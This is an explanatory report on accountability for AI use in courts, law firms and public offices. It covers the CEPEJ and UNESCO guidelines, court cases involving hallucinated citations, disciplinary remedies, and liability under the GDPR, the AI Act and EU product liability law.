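Separating product checks from access to cases would be better. An outside authority can examine a supplier's documentation, test results and security without seeing any judgments in progress. If it needs case material, the judicial council could select and anonymise files from closed cases. Judicial independence is a good reason to keep regulators out of a judge's deliberations, but it does not require judges to assess software without outside help.

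### What the international guidelines add

The CEPEJ guidelines are not binding, but they contain duties that most of the court policies above lack. Under them, courts should document any use of generative AI in making decisions, and parties have a right to know which parts of a judgment it helped produce. A sentence in the judgment could be enough, such as "The court used an AI system to prepare the chronology in paragraphs 4 to 9 and checked it against the file."

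CEPEJ also wants courts to introduce AI in stages, with an oversight committee in place before the first tool. Courts would start with administrative tasks. The last stage would be draft decisions in standardised procedures such as small claims where all the evidence is in documents. Cases involving children, fundamental rights or imprisonment require full human intervention, with AI limited to technical support. Courts must be able to return to their previous way of working if a tool does not improve the service.

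CEPEJ would allow only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making, a requirement that goes too far for current technology. Taken literally, it would exclude the large language models behind standard products such as Copilot and ChatGPT, the most common kind of generative AI that CEPEJ's survey found in courts. A court can meet the more practical part of the same passage by requiring the tool to give a source for each statement, so that a judge can check it.

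UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines cover a system's whole life, starting with procurement, and call for a clear allocation of responsibility, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. For a court, this means naming the tool's owner before signing the contract. The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, has also drafted an opinion on AI. The council of judges was due to adopt it at a meeting on 23–25 November 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Second meeting of the Working Group to draft the CCJE Opinion*.

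### A role chart for a mid-sized court

In the court with 40 judges and 400 AI summaries a month, the accountable owner should be a judge, since the owner decides which tasks AI may perform in judicial work. If the president appraises judges or starts disciplinary proceedings, the deputy president is a better choice, because judges will report problems more readily to someone who does not control their careers.

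The overseer can be a senior registrar who knows how case files work. She should compare a random sample of summaries with the files, but sampling alone finds errors slowly. If 2% of summaries are faulty, she would need to check about 150 for a 95% chance of finding one. At 20 a month, that takes more than seven months, so she also depends on the judges to report errors they find.

Suppose a judge notices that a summary has left out the date a tenant received notice. She corrects the omission in her own case and reports the fault that day, without saying how she intends to decide. The registrar tests the tool on similar closed files and, if the fault recurs, suspends the summaries and warns every judge who has used one in a pending case. Each judge then decides what to recheck. The registrar also tells the national body that approved the tool, because other courts may have the same problem.

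| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for | What they should not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding judge | The judge assigned to the case | The whole judgment, and checking all AI output used in it | Leave the review to someone else |
| Judge's assistant | Named clerk | Checking citations against the originals and recording where the judge used AI | Request a draft judgment on their own initiative |
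| Accountable owner | Deputy president | Permitted tools and tasks, training, and enough time for review | Ask judges to explain why they rejected an output |
| Designated overseer | Senior registrar, with a trained deputy | Testing tools, receiving incident reports and suspending a faulty tool | Read prompts in a pending case without the judge's agreement |
| IT lead | Head of the court's IT team | Security, access, logs and updates | Switch on new AI functions without the owner's approval |
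| DPO | Independent employee or outside adviser | Advice on administrative data, and on judicial data if the court chooses | Select tools or run them |
| Judicial data supervisor | The judge or judicial body named in national law | Complaints about personal data in court cases | Help design the processing it supervises |
| National judicial body | Judicial council or steering group | Approving and auditing tools, and warning other courts about faults | Audit its own tools without outside help |

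## When AI causes an error in a court case

Sometimes the judge, the clerk and the registrar all miss a false statement, and it ends up in a signed judgment. Lawyers also miss false statements in the documents they file. The error is usually a *hallucination*, such as a case or quotation that appears in an AI system's output as if it were real but does not exist. Once someone notices the error, the court has to correct the record, decide whether its ruling still stands and consider whether to discipline anyone. The last two decisions are separate, so a court can fine a judge without changing the judgment, or annul a judgment without punishing anyone.

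### Finding the error and raising it

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, began as a dispute between divorced parents over school fees. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits as a judge temporarily, had ordered that the two children stay at their private school while the father tried to appeal. Shortly before a hearing in May 2026, the father's lawyers pointed out 11 discrepancies in that judgment to the appeal judges. It cited *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, a case that did not exist, in five paragraphs. Other cases had the wrong reference or were credited with quotations from different judgments.

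The lawyers handled this in a way worth copying. The senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed the list, and the mother's lawyers agreed it was accurate. The two sides also established that the mother's junior counsel had not supplied the false references, although the judgment attributed some of them to her. If they had not done so, she could have faced a complaint over someone else's errors.

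Judge Opperman, one of the three appeal judges, chose not to ask the acting judge what had happened. She thought a private conversation in chambers would be improper because the parties could not observe it. For the same reason, a lawyer who finds a false citation should write to the court and copy in the other side. The lawyer should also file any appeal on time, without waiting for a reply.

Errors caused by AI can go unnoticed on appeal. *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) reached the Supreme Court of India after an insolvency tribunal in Mumbai had relied on six precedents. Three of the citations did not exist, and the other three included paragraphs that do not appear in the real judgments. The appeal tribunal listed all six in its own ruling and saw nothing wrong. The bank stated that its lawyers had never cited them and that the Mumbai tribunal had found them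 through its own research.

Opperman explains that errors like these are hard to catch because nobody has a chance to expose a false case before the decision if the judge adds it while writing the judgment. When a lawyer cites a false case, the opponent has that chance. A court can reduce the risk by having an assistant open every authority in a draft before the judge signs it, including those from the court's own research.

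South Africa's code of judicial conduct requires judges to inform a lawyer's professional body when they have clear evidence of the lawyer's professional misconduct.

### Correcting the record

Many legal systems let judges fix a clerical slip after signing but do not let them rewrite the decision. Rule 60(a) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and Article 267 of Spain's law on the judiciary both work this way. In the South African judgment, the acting judge cited one real appeal decision under a reference that does not exist, and correcting the reference would leave his reasoning as it was. But deleting *Lubbe* would remove an authority he relied on, so it calls for an appeal or a procedure that reopens the decision.

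Two US federal judges withdrew and replaced whole orders in 2025 after lawyers pointed out mistakes. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had paused a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and universities, and Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had ruled in a biopharmaceutical securities case, according to MeriTalk. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

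Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked both judges what had happened. Their letters are dated 20 and 21 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025). Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission or disclosure, against the policies of both his chambers and the school. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025). FedScoop reports that both judges also blamed the entry of drafts on the docket, the official case record, before the usual review.

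Neals responded with a written ban on AI and several levels of review, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders, Pledge New Safeguards*. In his letter, Wingate described an independent check by a second law clerk and a rule that staff attach a printed copy of every cited case to the draft.

The printed copies are probably the most useful of these controls. The intern had already ignored one AI policy and could ignore another, but nobody can print a case that does not exist. Someone still has to compare the quotations with the printed text. A court could prevent early publication by setting its filing system to keep an order off the docket until the judge personally releases the final version.

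Grassley also asked the judges to put their original orders back on the docket. This is sensible, because an appeal court and the public need the originals to see what changed. But another lawyer could find a restored order and cite it despite its errors. A court can prevent this by marking every page "withdrawn" and linking to the replacement.

### Whether the decision stands

India has the strictest rule. On 2 July 2026 its Supreme Court held that a ruling based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the invented material affected the result. It set aside both tribunals' rulings without expressing a view on who should win. It told the first tribunal to decide the case again, preferably within two weeks, and ordered the parties to leave everything as it was until then.

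Indian courts had sometimes been more lenient. According to the Lokmat Times, the Andhra Pradesh High Court found that a trial judge had cited AI-generated cases in a property dispute. The High Court issued a warning, then dismissed the challenge on its merits. The Supreme Court also took up the dispute and observed that relying on AI-generated cases might be misconduct and not just a legal error, as LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026) reports.

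The highest court in the Argentine province of Chubut took the opposite approach. In June 2025 a judge in Esquel had sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment contained a leftover line from an AI system that described a passage as ready to copy and paste. In October the local appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial. It accepted that the judgment might look properly reasoned, but it could not verify how the judge had reached those reasons.

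In *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut reversed that ruling on 13 March 2026. Chubut's code of criminal procedure allows a court to annul a decision only if an irregularity affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The judges held that breaking the province's compulsory rules on AI does not meet this test by itself, and that an appeal court should examine the reasons in the judgment rather than the tools the judge used to write it. They sent the case to a new panel, which had to consider the defence's original grounds of appeal for the first time.

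Colombia's Constitutional Court had also let an AI-assisted ruling stand, in judgment T-323 of 2024. In a case about an autistic child's health care, the judge had asked ChatGPT questions. The court found no breach of due process because the judge had not let the answers replace his own reasoning. Giammalva Bonfigli, in *Copiar y pegar*, compares the case with the Esquel annulment and notes that both courts relied on the principle of the *natural judge*, the right to have one's case decided by the judge appointed by law.

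In South Africa, lawyers for both parents agreed that the false citations did not make the judgment void. Two of the three appeal judges found the order correct and declined to discuss AI. Opperman reconsidered the mother's application under the real law and reached the same result. The father lost, and the court ordered him to pay the costs of the appeal, including those of two opposing counsel, even though his lawyers had exposed the errors.

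The Indian rule is simple and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but the parties bear the consequences of the mistake. The tribunal in Mumbai made its first order in August 2024, and almost two years later both sides had to start again. A party who deserved to lose could also win a new hearing because of one citation that made no difference to the decision.

The Chubut rule avoids that waste. Its weakness is that a defendant has to show harm without seeing how the judge reached the decision. If the judge relied on AI to assess the witnesses and the decision is well written, the defendant may have no evidence of harm.

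Opperman's method works best for false precedents, because an appeal court can look up the law and apply it itself. It works less well for false evidence, such as an AI summary that invented part of a witness's statement. If the judge believed the summary, the appeal judges cannot correct the finding without hearing the witness, so a new hearing is the better remedy. In either case, the court could relieve the party who exposed the error of the costs of proving it.

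### When using AI becomes delegation

Opperman also explains how AI use could breach the rule that judges may not delegate their decisions. She starts from section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court. She distinguishes AI that assists a judge from AI that decides. It is acceptable for AI to summarise, research, edit and help with drafting if the judge verifies the output and remains responsible for the judgment.

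She gives four reasons why the decision itself must remain with the judge. Judicial power belongs to human judges, they cannot delegate their duty to reason and decide, litigants are entitled to have a human decide their case, and nobody could properly hold a judge to account for reasoning that came from a machine. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have found that the father's section 34 right had been infringed.

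Opperman could not reach that conclusion. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe* but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Even proof that he had would not have settled the matter, because a judge can reach a decision unaided and then use a chatbot to find authorities for it. The Law Society of South Africa's *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026) therefore overstates the case in its heading, which presents it as one about an AI-drafted judgment. The other two judges also did not join Opperman's reasoning on delegation.

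Dutch courts faced a similar question about a human assistant. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia argued that the tribunal's assistant had written much of the award, and that the arbitrators had therefore failed to do their job personally. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected this argument, ruling that arbitrators may adopt an assistant's draft if they take the decisions and accept responsibility for the text. The case supports Opperman's distinction, though a chatbot's explanation of how it produced a passage is less reliable than a human assistant's.

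The South African law firm Webber Wentzel argues in *The right to a human judge* that this right is difficult, if not impossible, to enforce. Judges' deliberations are confidential, and the false citations were discovered only because the father's lawyers audited them. Chubut's highest court held that judges do not have to account for the materials they used or rejected, because having to do so would threaten their independence.

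That position conflicts with the Council of Europe's guidelines, under which courts tell the parties where they used AI. The guidelines' approach is better because it shows the parties which paragraphs to check without revealing what the judge thought of the evidence.

### Disciplining a judge

In April 2026 Spain's judicial council fined a judge €1,000 after he used ChatGPT to draft a judgment. apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he had uploaded all the documents in the case and forgotten to delete his questions from the text. The OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026) reports that he sat on a provincial court, where judges decide cases together, and had not told his colleagues.

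The official who brought the disciplinary case wanted a heavier penalty, with a 15-day suspension for a very serious breach and a fine of €501. He argued that the judge had used AI as a partial substitute for judging. Prosecutors asked the council to drop the case. ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* reports that the council's disciplinary commission rejected the heavier charge because it considered that the judge had used AI as support. It fined him by majority vote for disclosing information he had learned through his work.

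Press accounts of the fine do not date the draft, so it is unclear whether he wrote it before the council adopted Instruction 2/2026 that January. The timing did not affect the fine, which was based on an existing disclosure provision that does not mention AI. The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026) identifies the provision as Article 418.8 of the law on the judiciary. A judge who did the same today would also break the instruction, which prohibits entering case data into unapproved tools.

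Disclosure is much easier to prove than delegation, since the forgotten questions showed that the judge had given ChatGPT information about the case. But a penalty for disclosure does not address delegation, so a judge who relied just as heavily on an approved system would have disclosed nothing and might have escaped punishment.

The fine also did not settle what should happen to a judgment written this way. El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a forum of Spanish lawyers published in autumn 2026, points out that Spain has no procedural rule on the question. One contributor, Rafael Villafáñez Gallego, finds that Spain has so far responded mainly with penalties.

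South Africa also had to work out who could discipline an acting judge. The Judicial Conduct Committee has considered complaints against acting judges, but the constitution's procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. An acting judge's term may also end before anyone investigates. Courts can decline to appoint the person again, but this puts no finding on the public record and does not stop them from practising as a lawyer.

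Opperman therefore sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. Acting judges stay enrolled as lawyers while they serve, so the council can investigate them at any time. She described the discrepancies as a *prima facie* case of professional misconduct, one that calls for an answer, and left the findings to the council. Other countries that use part-time or temporary judges could avoid the uncertainty by naming the disciplinary body in the letter of appointment.

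South African judges also resolved at their 2026 conference to finalise a policy on which uses of AI are allowed and which are prohibited. Until they adopt it, an induction course warns acting judges in Johannesburg not to rely on AI for citations or case summaries.

In the United States, a senator can question federal judges but cannot discipline them. Complaints about their conduct go to councils of other judges. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley calls on every federal judge and the judiciary's national bodies to adopt formal measures on AI use. If each judge writes a policy only after an incident, litigants before other judges are left without that protection.

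### The lawyer who signs

A lawyer who signs a document is responsible for every citation in it, even if someone else did the research. In the South African case *Northbound*, senior counsel had assumed that the drafting team's citations were correct. The court held that the practitioner whose name is on the document must verify them, as VDMA's *South African Courts Weigh In on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains.

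Colombia's Supreme Court applied the same principle in *AC739-2026* on 13 February 2026. A lawyer had asked it to review a judgment from Villavicencio, and the judges found serious irregularities in the request. According to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT*, the lawyer admitted that he had used AI to save time and had not checked the result. The court held that he had litigated recklessly, fined him 15 times the monthly minimum wage and referred him to the disciplinary authorities in Bogotá. The ruling concerns lawyers' duties to a court, not employees' use of ChatGPT in general, despite the newspaper's headline.

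Recklessness is a useful standard because submitting a citation without looking it up is enough to meet it, and the court does not have to find that the lawyer meant to deceive anyone.

Penalties elsewhere vary widely. In July 2026 the high court of Galicia in Spain fined a lawyer €1,800 for including invented material in an appeal without checking it. The court called this a breach of the most elementary professional duties, according to Europa Press' *El TSXG multa a un abogado con 1.800 euros* (2026). Spanish courts can impose fines of €180 to €6,000 for bad faith in litigation, according to RUSSPAIN's *Why Spanish courts don't always punish AI mistakes*. The highest court of Río Negro, another Argentine province, only admonished a lawyer for putting false citations in an urgent claim about health care, according to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026).

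A court also has to decide what happens to the client's case. In Morón, near Buenos Aires, a lawyer filed an appeal that still contained parts of his exchange with an AI system. Diario Judicial reports that the appeal court held that using AI was not in itself a ground for nullity, and that the consequences depended on the quality of the arguments and whether anyone had suffered harm. This protects clients who did not know how their lawyer worked. If a filing contains false citations but also real arguments, the court could give the lawyer a few days to correct it at their own expense.

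Spain and India moved to define these duties for lawyers in 2026. The Spanish bar issued Circular 3/2026, which interprets its code of ethics on generative AI and the duty to verify. India's Supreme Court directed the Bar Council of India to set up a committee and prescribe a guiding principle and the discipline for a breach.

### The supervisor's separate duty

Supervisors have their own duty to oversee how their staff work. In another South African case, *Mavundla*, Judge Bezuidenhout held that supervision includes verifying any information that staff, including trainee lawyers, obtain from generative AI.

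The leading English authority is *Ayinde*, which the Divisional Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the second case, a solicitor relied on his client's research in an £89.4 million claim against a bank, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but decided not to start proceedings.

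The court then addressed leaders of the profession who had not signed anything, such as heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) and managing partners of law firms. The judges considered that adding to the existing guidance on AI would not be enough, and they called on these leaders to take practical and effective measures. They said that in future cases of this kind, the court will ask whether the leaders have met their responsibilities.

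This gives a managing partner a reason to prepare evidence before anything goes wrong. A useful file would contain the firm's AI policy, its training records and some recent documents on which someone has marked each citation as checked. The policy will not help much unless the firm can show that people follow it.

The American Bar Association divides the work in a similar way in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Lawyers who manage a firm must establish clear policies on generative AI. Those who supervise others must make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that lawyers and other staff comply with their professional duties. The lawyer who uses the tool must verify its output, and how much verification is needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and each state decides which rules bind its lawyers.

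"Reasonable efforts" is a lower standard than the one for signatories. A partner who supervises 20 people does not have to read every case they cite, but needs a system that would normally catch an invented case.

A 2026 English case, *Cork v Smith*, concerned supervision at Pinsent Masons, a large law firm. According to a footnote in the Indian Supreme Court's judgment, a junior associate accepted a quotation from a statute that the firm's internal AI program had made up, and the supervising partners did not notice. When the court asked about the quotation, the firm sent a letter with a misleading explanation that the program had also produced. The judge criticised the firm publicly but did not begin contempt proceedings, because there had been no deliberate dishonesty. The clients had to move to new lawyers, and the firm reported itself to the regulator.

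The letter is the more worrying failure because everyone knew by then that something was wrong. When a firm receives such a question from a court, a partner who did not work on the case should look up the sources by hand and write the reply without AI.

### Comparing the remedies

A court can combine several of the remedies in the table. Only correction and annulment change the ruling itself.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Who bears the burden | Example | What it leaves unsolved |
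|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Removes false material from the record | The court | Neals and Wingate replaced their orders | The cause of the error |
| Annulment | Gives the parties a new decision | Both parties, who must argue the case again | India's Supreme Court set aside two tribunal rulings | Delay and extra cost for people who did nothing wrong |
| Costs | Repays an opponent for wasted work | The lawyer, the firm or the client | In *Ayinde*, the barrister and the law centre that instructed her each had to pay £2,000 | Errors that the court itself made |
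| Fine | Punishes carelessness and may deter others | Usually the person who signed | €1,000 for the Spanish judge and €1,800 for the Galician lawyer | The parties' losses and the signatory's working conditions |
| Referral | Lets a professional body investigate | The signatory, and sometimes supervisors | Opperman sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council | The outcome of the case |

### Is it enough to punish the person who signed?

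There is a good case for holding only the signatory responsible. Courts and opponents know whose name is on a document, and a lawyer who expects to be punished for a false citation has a strong reason to check it. Sharing the blame among several people would weaken that incentive. One person can also manage the checking, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists.

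But the lawyer who signs a filing often does not control the conditions that cause the error. Suppose a firm files 50 documents a month with 20 citations each, and its drafting tool invents one citation in 200. That makes five false citations a month. If the lawyers who sign catch 80% of them, one still reaches a court every month. A fine may make one lawyer more careful, but the firm's other lawyers still have the same tool and the same deadlines.

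Checking all 1,000 citations at three minutes each would take 50 hours a month. A managing partner, unlike a junior lawyer, can decide to spend those hours or bill a client for them. If the firm does not provide the time, punishing only the junior lets the firm keep the savings from AI while the junior takes the risk.

The American orders also show the limits of naming a human supervisor. Judges Wingate and Neals were each both signatory and supervisor, so there was no separate manager to question. The process failed because it let a draft become a public order before the judge had reviewed it properly, and penalising either judge would not have changed how drafts reached the docket.

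Courts should hold the signatory responsible for the false citation and then examine the supervisor's system. If the firm had a working check and the lawyer bypassed it, only the lawyer should be penalised. If there was no check, or no time to do it, the court should also refer the managing partner or head of chambers and consider making the firm pay the costs. A trainee or intern who followed the office's normal practice should seldom be disciplined alone.

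## Who answers when an organisation's system errs

Judges and lawyers sign their documents, so a court knows whom to discipline for a false citation. An organisation's decision often has no signature, and several people may have contributed to it.

The fraud-scoring software merged the benefits claimant's records with a namesake's and gave her a score of 82. The caseworker approved a suspension, and the office withheld €900 a month for two months. The claimant paid her rent late and owed her landlord €120 in charges. The office, the software company, the head of the office and the caseworker all had a part in this, but they are accountable for different things, and not all of them are accountable to the claimant.

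### What the office owes the claimant

The claimant can recover the €1,800 through an ordinary benefits appeal. For the €120 and any distress, she can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers harm caused by a breach of the regulation. She would normally claim against the controller, which here is the office. The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate, and the office acted on data that belonged to someone else.

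The office cannot escape liability simply by blaming the caseworker, who had instructions to compare dates of birth. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in April 2024, in a case against juris, a German legal database company. A lawyer had told juris to stop sending him advertising, but it kept sending him leaflets. The company argued that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee may not have followed instructions. The court held that a controller must make sure its staff apply its instructions correctly, so an employee's failure is no excuse by itself. To avoid paying compensation, juris would have to prove that no breach of its own duties had caused the damage.

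One possible defence for an organisation, according to Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024), is that the employee acted outside their duties and for their own purposes. That might cover a caseworker who suspended a former partner's payments out of spite, but it would not cover one who hurried through forty files.

Compensation is often small. The claimant has to prove damage, although it need not be serious, and a court cannot use the criteria for fines to set the amount. If the software merged the records of 200 people, and one in 20 of them claimed and received €500, the office would pay €5,000 in total. That is far less than the cost of another reviewer, so if compensation were the only consequence, the office would save money by carrying on without one.

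### Fining a company without naming a culprit

Regulators can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. For years it was unclear whether a German regulator first had to find an individual at fault.

The case that settled this concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a property company with about 163,000 homes. It kept tenants' payslips, tax records and bank statements in an electronic archive that could not delete them. In June 2017 the Berlin data protection authority inspected the archive, then asked the company to erase what it no longer needed. The company said it could not do so for technical and legal reasons. In October 2019 the authority fined it about €14.5 million. A Berlin court threw out the fine because German law required an offence by one of the company's managers or representatives,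 and the authority had not established one.

In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the CJEU held that national law may not make a fine on a company depend on first attributing the breach to an identified person. A company answers for anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, however junior, even if its management took no part in the breach and did not know about it.

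The Court held, however, that a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. A breach meets this test if the controller "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not know which rule it was breaking.

The law firm Heuking (2023) points out that the Court did not explain how to establish a company's intention or negligence separately from that of any individual. This matters for AI systems because several people often share the fault. In the benefits office, the buyer may never have asked how the software matches records, the IT desk may have filed away a complaint about the software without reading it, and the caseworker may have had no time. Each lapse might look minor, but together they could amount to negligence by the office.

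A company's fault is easiest to prove when it has been warned. The regulator had warned Deutsche Wohnen before the period covered by its fine. A test in which reviewers missed 45% of planted errors would be similar evidence, because managers who had read the result could hardly claim ignorance. Avoiding such tests would be no safer, because a regulator that sets a GDPR fine has to consider the controller's technical and organisational measures and anything it did to limit the damage.

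The latest ruling in the German case supports testing and repairing. In June 2026 the Berlin court confirmed the breach, finding that the company could reasonably have protected former tenants' data better and deleted it in time, according to the regulator's press release (BlnBDI, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)*, 2026). But the court cut the fine to €900,000, about 6% of the original, because the company had cooperated and worked on a technical solution (Lauwereys, *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*, 2026). Both sides could still appeal (MLex, *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m*, 2026).

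Outsourcing the scoring would not necessarily protect the benefits office. In a Lithuanian case decided on the same day as *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court held that a regulator may fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf. IAPP's *The CJEU rules on the liability of controllers* lists the exceptions, including cases where the processor uses the data for its own purposes or in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements.

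Public bodies may be exempt from fines, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators can fine them. Germany generally does not allow such fines. The regulator can still reprimand a public body, order it to change the system or ban the processing.

### Fines under the AI Act

A deployer that breaches Article 26 of the AI Act, for instance by not assigning a competent person to oversee a high-risk system, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* lists the same maximum for providers that breach their main obligations. The limit is the lower of the two figures for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger ones called small mid-caps. A company with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face at most €3 million if it counts as a small mid-cap, and €15 million if it does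 not.

These are maximum fines. When setting the amount, the authority has to weigh the number of people affected, the harm they suffered, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and what the company did to prevent and repair it. It must also consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, so a deployer that has paid a fine under the GDPR can expect some reduction. As with the GDPR, each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies.

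Until Article 26 of the AI Act first applies in December 2027, an employer that uses a CV ranker carelessly may breach data protection or discrimination law, but not the Act's oversight rules.

Fines do not go to the person harmed, and the Act gives her no claim for compensation. She can complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, unless other EU law already provides one. The explanation may be more useful to her than a complaint, because she needs to know whether the software, the data or the reviewer failed before she can decide whom to sue.

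### The provider and the new product liability rules

A new EU directive on product liability covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. It exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

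A claimant under the directive has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving this is hard with AI because the evidence is usually on the manufacturer's computers. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose it, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

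A manufacturer cannot reduce an injured person's compensation by blaming an inattentive human overseer for missing the error, because its liability to that person stays the same even if someone else also contributed to the damage. It also cannot exclude that liability by contract.

The directive would still do little for the benefits claimant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. Her €120 in late charges is purely financial, so she would have a claim only if she had also suffered a harm the directive covers, such as a diagnosed illness caused by the suspension. A patient who had a stroke in the waiting room after a triage tool ranked them too low would have a much stronger claim.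 The new rules will therefore matter more in hospitals than in hiring, lending or welfare.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has implemented it, so anyone relying on this one should check the national law. States may differ on whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product.

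A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue on the basis of fault. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer notes that no successor is planned.

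Losing the directive may matter less than it seems. Wilson and colleagues report criticism that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a "human in the loop". A caseworker decided to suspend the benefits claimant's payment, so she might have gained nothing from the directive. She depends on national law, as she would have before 2022.

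### What the contract decides

The claimant will usually sue the office, because it made the decision and she can identify it. The contract between the office and the software company then largely determines which of them bears the cost.

The cap on the supplier's liability is the clause to read first. If the cap is one year's licence fee of €50,000, and a software fault obliges the office to pay 300 claimants €500 each, the office owes €150,000 and can recover only €50,000 from the supplier. Many legal systems do not let a supplier limit its liability for fraud, so the cap may not apply if the office can prove that the supplier deliberately hid the fault.

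A good contract makes such proof easier. It can require the supplier to list the faults it knows about, report new ones within a fixed time, keep test results and let the office inspect them. If the office later learns that the supplier knew about the merged records, it can point to a promise the supplier broke.

Such promises are harder to obtain when several companies built the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this the "many hands problem" in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the provider's disclosure duties do not adequately deal with responsibility split among the companies that make the model, build it into a product and use the product. A supplier cannot disclose what it does not know about a model it licensed. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act partly address this problem. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a new fine for breaching the parts of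 Article 25 that require companies in this chain to share information and technical access.

Contracts also matter when an organisation buys human review from another firm, such as one whose doctors check an AI system's reports. Bauer argues that until late 2027 contracts, if anything, will determine whether such review is genuine. This is true of the AI Act but too broad overall, because data protection regulators can already examine sham reviews under Article 22 of the GDPR.

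The buyer could demand a fixed payment for every report that nobody properly checked. Whether a court would enforce this depends on the country. English courts refuse only if the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the buyer, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human skill as such an interest. The buyer should also ask about the firm's insurance, because insurers began to exclude generative AI from some policies in January 2026, and a firm with neither cover nor capital would probably be unable to pay.

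A contract between the two companies cannot remove the office's own duties. The office remains the controller and the deployer, and the claimant never agreed to the cap.

### Reasonable steps by the accountable owner

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act makes the head of the office personally liable for the office's breach. The UK's Senior Managers regime for financial firms goes further, because a regulator can penalise the manager as well as the firm. It has to establish three things:

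- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
- The manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

The regulator must prove that a manager failed to act reasonably, so a bad outcome alone is not enough. Parliament originally planned to put the burden of proof on managers, but dropped the idea before the regime began. The regulator looks at what the manager knew or should have known, whom they delegated to, how they supervised that person and what else they could have done.

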